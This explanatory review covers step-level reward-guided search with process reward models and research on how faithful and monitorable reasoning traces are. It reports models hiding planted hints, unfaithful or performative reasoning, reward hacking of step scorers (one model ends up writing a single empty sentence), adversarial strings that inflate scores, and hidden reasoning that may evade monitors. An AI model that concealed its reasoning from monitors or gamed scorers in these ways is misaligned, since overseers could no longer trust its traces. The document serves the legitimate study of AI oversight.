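# Step-level reward-guided search and the faithfulness and monitorability of reasoning traces

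## What is step-level reward-guided search?

Step-level reward-guided search is a method for improving a language model's answers without changing the model. The model reasons one step at a time and writes several candidates for each step. A second model scores the candidates, and a program keeps those with the highest scores and discards the rest. The user receives the remaining reasoning and its answer. Researchers have applied the method mostly to mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a long solution.

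People, and programs acting for them, also read written reasoning to find out what a model is doing and to catch misbehaviour such as cheating on a test. This works only to the extent that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. The scoring model receives only the text, not the computation behind it, so a search that keeps the best-scoring text may favour reasoning that looks correct over reasoning that shows where the answer came from. It is an open question whether this happens in practice and, if so, how much less a reader can learn about the model from its reasoning.

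### Traces, steps and scorers

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Before a trace can be scored in parts, a program has to split it into steps, usually at blank lines. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions this way, and *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule inside the long "thinking" passage that newer reasoning models write before they answer. The rule suits algebra better than program code because code is nested, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Splitting code at every line can make a valid fragment look like a mistake.

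An outcome reward model scores only finished solutions. Developers train it on many sampled solutions, each labeled by whether the final answer was right. A program can produce these labels at almost no cost, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also gets a good label. A step scorer, known in the literature as a process reward model (PRM), instead gives a score after every step. It is usually a language model retrained to output these scores as numbers between 0 and 1.

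People supplied the step labels in the best-known case, the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). The labellers read solutions that a model built on GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a benchmark of hard school-level mathematics. They marked each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers chose many of the solutions because the current scorer rated them highly even though their final answers were wrong.

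The labelling instructions required a neutral step to be correct, reasonable and appropriate, and to contain only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step had to meet the same conditions and also make progress. Steps were therefore labelled partly on how easy they were to check as well as on whether they were right, and neither quality depends on whether the step played any part in producing the answer.

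Human labels are expensive, so much of the later work replaces them with rollouts. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after that step, had another model finish it eight times, and compared the eight answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of completions that were correct. The hard label is 1 if at least one was correct and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, without human annotators. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of successes a step needed to count as good and found that requiring only one worked best.

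A large language model can also do the labelling. Zhang and colleagues had one judge every step and kept only the solutions where its labels and the rollouts placed the error at the same point, about 40 per cent of the data. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, used a model to label reasoning in 14 subjects, including law and biology. They checked a small sample by hand and agreed with the model on 83 per cent of the traces it had passed and 70 per cent of those it had faulted.

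Some newer scorers, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, generate a critique of the step and then a verdict, and the score is often just the probability the scorer assigns to "yes" as against "no". A person can read the critique, but it is also generated text and raises the same doubts as the trace.

### What a high score means

A human label records whether a step is correct, while a rollout label estimates how likely the trace up to that step, called the prefix, is to lead to a correct answer. That likelihood depends on the model that writes the rest of the trace. Zhang and colleagues use the name "value model" only for scorers that predict this likelihood. The two kinds of label can disagree because a model can recover from an incorrect step or fail after a correct start.

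How to combine step scores into one score for a trace depends on whether they judge each step's correctness or forecast the trace's success. Lightman and colleagues multiplied correctness scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are treated as independent. Taking the minimum score did almost as well in their test (77.6 per cent of problems solved, against 78.2), and the product has a slight bias against long solutions. Multiplying forecasts doesn't make sense. Suppose completions succeed half the time after step one, half the time after step two, and always after step three. The product is 0.25, although the finished trace is certain to be right. The last score, 1.0, already takes the earlier steps into account. As one would expect, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for scorers trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked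 best for those trained on human or model judgements.

This choice affects what the selected traces contain. The minimum rule gives a trace a low score if any single step scores low, whatever the reason. Under the last-score rule, an awkward passage in the middle affects the final selection only if it also lowers the score at the end.

### One algorithm with different settings

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) defines step-level beam search in a general form that includes simpler methods. The program keeps *w* unfinished traces. For each, the model samples *b* possible next steps, which makes about *N* = *w* × *b* candidates. The scorer rates every candidate, the program keeps the best *w*, and the process repeats until the traces reach an answer. The program then compares the finished traces and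 returns one.

| Method | Unfinished traces kept | Next steps sampled for each | When the scores decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | 1 | Once, among finished traces |
| Greedy step selection | 1 | N | At every step |
| Beam search | Between 1 and N | N divided by the number kept | At every step, and again at the end |
| Tree search | No fixed number | Varies | Whenever the program picks a branch to extend |

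With *w* = *N*, the program discards nothing until the end. This is best-of-N, which samples N complete traces and returns the highest scorer. With *w* = 1, the program chooses one step at a time and cannot go back. Beam search lies between the two. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) used 4 to 100 candidates per round, over at most 24 rounds. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four prefixes and expanded each into as many as twelve, so the scorer ranked up to 48 candidates at every step.

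In tree search, branches don't have to advance together. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished trace anywhere in the tree. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares it with the other search methods. Monte Carlo tree search walks down the tree towards promising but under-explored branches, adds new steps there, lets the model continue to an answer, scores that ending, and passes the score back up to every step on the path. Because each addition requires generating a whole solution, *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) rejects the method for long traces and prefers beam search as a compromise between computation and the risk of committing too early.

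An invented example shows the settings at work. Six concert tickets cost 40 euros each, and the group gets 25 per cent off. How much does it pay? The model proposes three first steps, and a scorer trained on correctness labels rates them:

- A: "Six tickets cost 6 × 40 = 240 euros." Score 0.92.
- B: "With the discount, one ticket costs 40 − 10 = 30 euros." Score 0.88.
- C: "A quarter off means paying for 6 − 0.25 = 5.75 tickets." Score 0.31.

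Greedy selection keeps A and discards the others. A beam of two keeps A and B. Best-of-3 would complete all three before comparing them.

Suppose the beam search continues. The best next step after A is "25 per cent of 240 is 60, so the group pays 180", with a score of 0.95. After B it is "6 × 30 = 180", with 0.97. Both traces are now complete and correct. A ranks higher by the product of its scores, 0.874 against 0.854, and also by the minimum, while B ranks higher by the last score. Both traces give the answer as 180 euros, so the choice of rule affects only which reasoning the user reads.

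Step C is false, so a correctness scorer removes it in the first round. A scorer trained on rollouts might score it higher. If the model tends to start over after reaching the odd result of 5.75 tickets, five out of eight completions could still reach 180, giving C a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of 1. A trace through C would then contain a mistake and its correction, which the traces through A and B do not.

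### What the method gains

The evidence for step scorers comes largely from best-of-N experiments. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Choosing a solution by its step scores solved 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for choosing by an outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. The lead over both alternatives grew with the number of samples. The two scorers were trained on different data, but the step scorer also did better in a smaller experiment where the data were the same and only the kind of label differed.

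Later studies found smaller margins. With 256 samples per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, Shao and colleagues solved 47.0 per cent of the same 500 problems using step scores and 45.4 per cent using majority vote. Zhang and colleagues compared scorers on eight samples per problem across seven benchmarks. Majority vote averaged 66.2 per cent. Their own large step scorer averaged 69.3 per cent and an outcome reward model of the same size averaged 68.9, so scoring the steps separately added very little there. Every step scorer from other teams scored below the vote, but the comparison multiplied the step scores, which disadvantages scorers trained on rollouts.

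Using the scores to steer generation does not necessarily produce more accurate answers than using them to choose among finished traces. Cinquin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 23 mathematical benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching scorer. Best-of-8, which chooses among finished traces, solved 72.7 per cent of problems on average, compared with up to 71.9 per cent for beam search and 71.2 per cent for Monte Carlo tree search. Neither search differed significantly from best-of-8, and both generated considerably more text. Greedy selection did slightly but significantly worse, and best-first search solved only 46.0 per cent. These results come from a single pairing of model and scorer, so others may behave differently. Joo and Klabjan attribute such poor results to over-optimization, which means pursuing an imperfect score past the point where it helps.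 Their method keeps a more varied set of prefixes without changing the model or scorer, and it improved step-guided search by 17 to 35 per cent on average.

The gains also depend on the subject. Zeng and colleagues used a scorer trained on mathematics to weight the votes of 16 traces per question. Compared with a plain vote, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history. Retraining on many subjects helped. In law, their retrained scorer beat the plain vote by 7.9 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the mathematics scorer.

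### Where it is used

By 2026, research on step scorers had spread well beyond mathematics. Zheng and colleagues list work on code generation, database queries, translation, question answering over retrieved documents, image-based reasoning, robotics, web-browsing agents, medicine and finance. Much of the research on search itself still uses small open models. The 2026 beam-search experiments described above used models of 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. It remains unclear how many of those commercial systems run such a search when they answer users.

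*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists step scorers and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. With step scorers, the developers found it hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model learns to get high scores instead of solving the problem, and that retraining the scorer to keep up takes extra resources. For mathematics, DeepSeek rewarded the final answer, giving 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

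These objections mainly concern a training recipe, and DeepSeek adds that they do not prove the methods cannot produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek still used selection after training. Majority voting raised the finished model's accuracy on a 2024 competition exam from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent, and DeepSeek suggests Monte Carlo tree search as another method that could complement the model's long reasoning.

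### Selection and training

The same scorer can be used for selection or for training, and the two are easy to confuse. In selection, the scorer only picks among things the model has already written. The model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, don't change, so without the scorer it writes exactly as before. In training, an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the weights, which makes high-scoring steps more likely in everything the model writes afterwards, even without the scorer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes search at inference time from training but considers them closely related, because both favour traces with high reward.

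Shao and colleagues used one kind of scorer both to train a model and to select among its answers. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on step scores raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent when it wrote a single answer with no help. Selecting among many answers from the trained model raised accuracy to 43.5 per cent. Only this second gain requires the scorer after training.

The distinction between search and training matters for oversight because training against a monitor of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent, while a model with fixed weights learns nothing from having its traces discarded. This separation ends once a model is trained on the traces the search keeps, because whatever the search selected for then passes into that model's weights. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* uses beam search over steps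 proposed by several teacher models to produce training traces for another model. Zheng and colleagues describe the whole field as a loop in which scorers help generate the next round of training data.

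## What do faithfulness and monitorability mean, and how are they measured?

A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable to the extent that a given monitor, either a person or a model, can read it and detect a specified property of the behaviour, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* and distinguish four properties. Two of them concern a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

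| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | The developer releases a trace or a summary |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the internal computation? | Activations encode the content of a step and help to cause the output |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a monitor detect the target property? | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases |
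| Mechanistic localizability | Does a compact part of the model control the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |

A reasoning trace can be faithful or monitorable without being both. If a model wrote several paragraphs of invented reasoning and then truthfully stated whether its program cheats, a monitor could use that statement to catch every case of cheating, even though most of the trace was made up. An exact account of a subtle memory error is faithful but useless to a monitor that can't follow it. Li, Ma and colleagues report a real case of monitor failure in security analysis, in which a panel of models judged traces poorly despite some causal evidence that the stated reasoning mattered.

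Their other experiment had the opposite result. The model DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. When the prompt added that a "Stanford professor" preferred an answer about trade routes, the model switched to that answer. A monitor built on GPT-5.4, given the question, trace, final answer and correct answer, correctly classified all 22 test cases as swayed or unswayed. A rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the trace helped. Seven attempts to find where in the model the professor's opinion took effect failed. Of the traces examined, 73 per cent mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't prove that the opinion affected the answer in the way the trace describes.

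Definitions of monitorability vary. Li, Ma and colleagues define it relative to a class of monitors, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls it an intrinsic property of the model, though its score depends on the monitor used. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition that also counts what an observer can learn from actions, outputs and other evidence. The narrower definition, which covers only detection from the reasoning trace, isolates what reading the trace contributes.

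### Faithful is not the same as correct

In the earlier ticket example, the model wrote that six tickets cost 240 euros and that a 25 per cent discount leaves 180. Suppose it had actually copied 180 from a leaked answer key. Every step would still be true, but the trace would be unfaithful. The false step about paying for 5.75 tickets would be faithful if the model calculated with that number, though a correctness scorer would still score the first trace higher.

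When a model's final answer is wrong, a bad step in its reasoning may be a mistake rather than a sign of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded wrong answers in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* when they searched mathematics and science traces for silently corrected errors and illogical shortcuts.

In work on summarisation and on answering questions from retrieved documents, "faithful" usually means instead that a source document supports what the text says. A summary can be fully faithful in this sense even if the accompanying trace is an inaccurate account of how the model wrote it.

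### Planting a hint

The most common faithfulness test uses a planted hint, such as the professor's opinion. Researchers ask a question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these traces that mention it. Since only the hint differs between the two prompts, researchers know one likely cause of the new answer without looking inside the model.

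The hint can be a professor's opinion, a metadata tag that contains the answer, or black squares that mark the correct option in worked examples. Researchers also differ in what they count as disclosure. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, required the trace to acknowledge that the hint determined or changed the answer. Merely noting the professor's view did not count. Even under this strict standard, the test covers only the influence that researchers planted, so a trace can pass and still leave out other influences.

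### Editing the trace

Other tests alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short after each sentence, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them, or replaced them with rows of dots. One question stated that 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so its answer depended on the written step.

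How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly by task. On algebra word problems, the answers with the full trace and with no trace differed more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, they differed less than 10 per cent of the time. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the 2023 model was not using the extra length for hidden calculation.

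Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. In AISI tests that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model can solve a problem this way, cutting the trace may leave the answer unchanged because the model never needed the trace.

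A trace can be faithful even if altering it leaves the answer unchanged, because it may accurately describe a calculation that the model could also do without writing it out. A changed answer does not establish that the trace is faithful either. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer at each step of the trace. In some models, the trace led towards the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. In others, the hinted answer was already highly probable before the trace began, and the trace acknowledged the hint.

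### Intervening on activations

Editing the text of a reasoning step may not show whether the model originally relied on that step. The model may follow the altered step simply because it rereads the text, even if it had reached its original answer another way. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) therefore changes the activations behind the text without changing the text itself.

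Their puzzles chain together facts about invented names. Suppose the prompt includes the facts that Morv's guide is Tesk and Tesk's guide is Grun, and the question is who guides Morv's guide. The model writes "Tesk" as its first step and answers "Grun". The researchers prepare a second version in which Morv's guide is Belno, and record the activations where the model writes that name. They then rerun the original puzzle and insert the recorded activations at the word "Tesk". If the final answer changes to Belno's guide, the model was using the content of that step. Because the researchers predict one specific new answer, they can distinguish a meaningful change from general disruption.

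In Qwen3-4B, 76.9 per cent of stated steps passed this test, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers inserted the activations at random positions. Editing the text of the same steps changed the answer more often, in 88.2 per cent of cases, and the gap between the two tests was widest on the easiest puzzles. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B passed 54.8 per cent of the time overall, and its rate fell from 68.4 per cent on two-step puzzles to 29.7 per cent on six-step ones. These results come from artificial lookups by two small models from one family, and results may differ for mathematics or code.

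A model's decision can also be predicted from its activations before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), simple classifiers predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether a model would call an external tool, using only activations from before the first word of reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a similar result for final answers, and pushing the activations in the direction the classifier had found could flip the answer. But the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so the experiment does not establish that the model had committed to an answer in advance and then justified it.

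### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three requirements. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output, they are:

- Sufficiency: H(O|Z) is low. Someone who knows the trace has little remaining uncertainty about the answer.
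- Completeness: I(X;O|Z) is close to zero. Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: changing Z changes O.

Researchers can test whether a trace is complete by planting a hint in the question, and whether it is necessary by cutting the trace. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that 89.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence, compared with 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A measure of necessity based on blocking access to the trace ranked the DeepSeek-R1 model higher. Another, based on the answer's sensitivity to each word, ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as the judges had.

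Researchers disagree about whether a trace must be complete to be faithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the usual result in three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They reject the conclusion that these traces are unfaithful. They argue that a model's computation runs through many parts at once and any short text has to leave most of it out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

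They support this with other tests of the same traces. When they replaced the trace with dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also took a trace written with the hint and placed it after the same question without the hint. This made the hinted answer more probable, so the hint had affected the answer partly through the trace, even where the trace never mentioned it.

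Their third argument uses repeated sampling. If a trace omits the hint only because it is compressed, further attempts should sometimes include it. They define faithful@k as the chance that at least one of k traces discloses the hint. If 2 of 10 sampled traces disclose it, faithful@1 is 20 per cent and faithful@4 is 67 per cent, because 70 of the 210 possible sets of four traces contain neither of the two. In their experiments with the professor's hint, faithful@16 was nearly 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two.

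The opposing argument is based on what a reader needs to know. Lewis-Lim and colleagues count a trace as unfaithful if it omits a decisive hint, even when the trace's text influences the answer. Jia and colleagues treat the omission as a failure of completeness because the trace lacks a reason for the answer that is present in the prompt. Readers also normally receive one trace, not sixteen, and a model could have a high faithful@16 while being faithful only occasionally. Zaman and Srivastava reply that, if this were the case, disclosure should rise at similar rates for every kind of hint with more attempts, but in the small models it barely rose for metadata and black squares. This result also limits their own explanation, since more attempts did little to reveal those hints.

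The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to judge whether a trace disclosed the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. But their findings held when they repeated the dots test, and another that removes single steps from the model's weights, on traces without even the hint's keywords. Their work is strong evidence that a trace can take part in the reasoning without naming the hint. It is less useful for a monitor that has to find the hint, because the monitor can't see an omitted hint in the trace, whether the omission is due to compression or something else.

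### What a monitor can learn in principle

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a trace could help a monitor. A model receives a prompt X, writes a trace Z and produces an output O. The monitor wants to know Y, a property of the output such as whether a program merely hard-codes the answers to visible tests. An ideal monitor with only the prompt can already guess Y with some accuracy. The gain δ from also reading the trace satisfies

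0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X) measures how much the trace reveals about Y beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, reading the trace cannot help predict Y. If it is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the gain in accuracy is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property, an ideal guess from the prompt is right at least half the time, so the gain can never exceed 50 points. The limit reaches 50 points at 0.125 nats, so it is informative only below that value.

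A trace can say a great deal about the output and still be useless to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues show this by splitting the information in two:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The left side is all the information the trace gives about the output. The right side splits this into information about the property, which the monitor needs, and the remainder. If the left side is zero, both parts are zero, so a positive I(O;Z|X) is necessary for monitorability. It is not sufficient, because all the information may be in the remainder. For example, a trace might reveal a program's variable names and sorting method, which are equally common in honest and cheating programs. A reader could then predict much of the code without learning whether it cheats. A positive I(O;Z|X) does not establish faithfulness either, because the trace may be only an after-the-fact explanation of the output.

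Real monitors are less accurate than the ideal monitor because of two kinds of error. The information gap is the error in predicting the output from the trace. If the trace mentions "a lookup approach", a monitor might predict ordinary caching when the model is about to hard-code the answers. The elicitation error is the error in judging the property once the output is known, as when the monitor predicts hard-coding but does not classify it as cheating. The loss in accuracy is at most √(2·(information gap + elicitation error)), where both terms measure how far the monitor's probabilities are from the true ones. A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, but it can still misjudge the property. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. They also turn I(O;Z|X) into a training reward.

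The gain δ depends on which traces the monitor receives, so a search that delivers different traces could change δ even if the model and monitor stay the same.

### Scoring a monitor

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) measures monitorability with several kinds of tests. In intervention tests, the monitor looks for the influence of an intervention, such as a planted hint, in the trace. Process tests check whether the trace reveals the steps a task requires. In outcome-property tests, the monitor uses the trace to predict a feature of the final response.

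Accuracy is a poor score when misbehaviour is rare. If 50 of 1,000 programs cheat, a monitor that flags nothing is right 95 per cent of the time. A common alternative, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses under the name g-mean², multiplies sensitivity (the share of cheating programs that the monitor flags) by specificity (the share of honest programs that it passes). A monitor that flags nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor that flags 40 of the 50 cheating programs and passes 855 of the 950 honest ones has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it scores 0.72. A good score can still mean many false alarms, since only 40 of the 135 programs this monitor flags actually cheat.

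When a test uses planted hints, the monitor's sensitivity needs correcting because a model would sometimes have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose 10 of 100 answers match the hinted option without the hint and 40 do with it. At least 30 of those 40, or 75 per cent, are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 24 of the 40, its raw sensitivity is 0.60. The formula in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) divides this by 0.75 to get 0.80, and caps results at 1.

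*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that this corrected figure is only an upper limit. If the hint caused 30 answers and all 24 flags fall on them, the monitor has found 80 per cent. If 10 of the flags instead fall on the answers that would have matched anyway, it has found only 14 of the 30, or 47 per cent. More data does not necessarily narrow this range.

### How faithful are ordinary traces?

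The baseline for step-level search is what models write without it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the widest hint test covered here, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking passages but only 28.6 per cent of the answer texts, so what a monitor can detect also depends on which part of the response it reads.

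These rates depend heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where one of five kinds of hint had changed the answer. The first method searched for keywords, and the second sent traces without a keyword match to a panel of three models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

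| Hint | Keywords | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information about the grader | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Most of the disagreement over opinions concerns traces that mention the opinion without treating it as a reason. The choice of judge also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. A study of search would therefore need to use the same model, hints and judge with and without the search to attribute a change in disclosure to selection.

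Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York and, separately, the reverse. Some models regularly answered yes to both or no to both in such pairs, and adjusted the facts or the argument to fit. In tests of models available in early 2025 on 7,400 pairs, the researchers classified between 3 and 19 per cent of pairs as unfaithful, depending on the model. The rate was 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, so the trace could accurately reflect inconsistent recall.

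*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines individual steps, so its measurements come closest to the units that a step scorer rates. It estimates from a model's activations when the model has settled on the correct answer, and compares this with when the answer appears in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps on average. In 58 per cent of the mismatches, the internal estimate had already stabilised while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. The comparison measures timing rather than truthfulness, and the model could be using some of the later text to check an answer it has already found.

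Most of these baselines come from open models or systems released by early 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked newer frontier models in AISI's pre-release tests (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

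## Do step scorers recognise sound reasoning or text that looks sound?

A step scorer receives only the question and the written steps, so it gives identically worded traces the same scores, however the model produced them. The ticket trace scores the same whether the model calculated 180 or copied it from the leaked answer key. The scorer can therefore check correctness from the text and reward it, but it cannot directly reward faithfulness, which depends on how the model reached its answer.

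A scorer can still affect faithfulness indirectly because honest and misleading traces often differ in wording. An honest trace may include a false start or an acknowledged guess that a misleading one leaves out. A search keeps or discards such passages depending on which features of the text raise or lower the score. Researchers have studied this mainly by editing traces and measuring how the scores change.

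### Does the solution fit the question?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much three step scorers and one outcome reward model rely on the question and on the solution's steps. They removed the question, swapped it for another, changed its numbers, or cut steps from the solution. Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had a larger one, especially on school-level word problems. Scores also changed a great deal when they deleted every step and left only the final answer.

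A small step scorer chose among 16 solutions almost as well without the question as with it. Accuracy averaged 66.1 per cent on four benchmarks without the question and 66.5 per cent with it, compared with 64.4 per cent for a single unselected solution.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. By "causality" they mean the logical link between question and solution, not whether the written steps caused the model's answer. Part of the explanation for the result is that a solution usually repeats the figures it uses, so a scorer can often infer the problem from them. The large effect of changing the numbers also suggests that the scorers do compare question and solution when they have both.

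### Eight ways to edit a trace

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested step scorers in three stages that put increasing pressure on the scores. In the first, they had GPT-4o edit traces from ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. Four kinds of edit changed only the presentation, while four others added a false assumption or broke the link between solution and question.

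The scorers came from two families. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success, so a trace's score is that of its last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to detect the first error, so a trace's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
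| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changing a trace's style had almost no effect on its score, while logical errors had very uneven effects. An invented assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20, lowered a trace's score by 0.78 on average with the Qwen scorer but only 0.15 with Skywork. Even with Qwen, many of the corrupted traces kept high scores.

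The study's results for unrelated questions conflict. According to its text and plots, Skywork typically lowered the score by about 0.8, while Qwen left it nearly unchanged. The averages in its table show the opposite pattern. Either way, a scorer can give a high score to a solution of the wrong problem, but it is unclear which of the two does so more often.

### Scores under optimisation

In the second stage, Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to find strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They then added the strings to eight flawed solutions not used in the optimisation. With 100 added tokens (words or word fragments), the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer rose from 0.305 to 0.924, while the average from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.320 to 0.377. The Qwen scorer's average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The researchers attribute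 this to its minimum rule, under which raising one step's score does not help while another stays low. A model writing normally is unlikely to produce such strings, so the experiment indicates the scorers' worst-case error rather than their typical error.

In the third stage, they trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, with step scores as the only reward. Scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. With the Skywork scorer, the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen scorer, it ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical claim and therefore no error, so a scorer that penalises only errors gives it the highest score.

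The researchers then estimated how much of the gain with Skywork came from style. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 for the untrained model and 0.641 for the trained one. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, erasing 43 per cent of the gain. The other 57 per cent did not depend on the exact wording, but it can hardly reflect correct reasoning, because accuracy was near zero.

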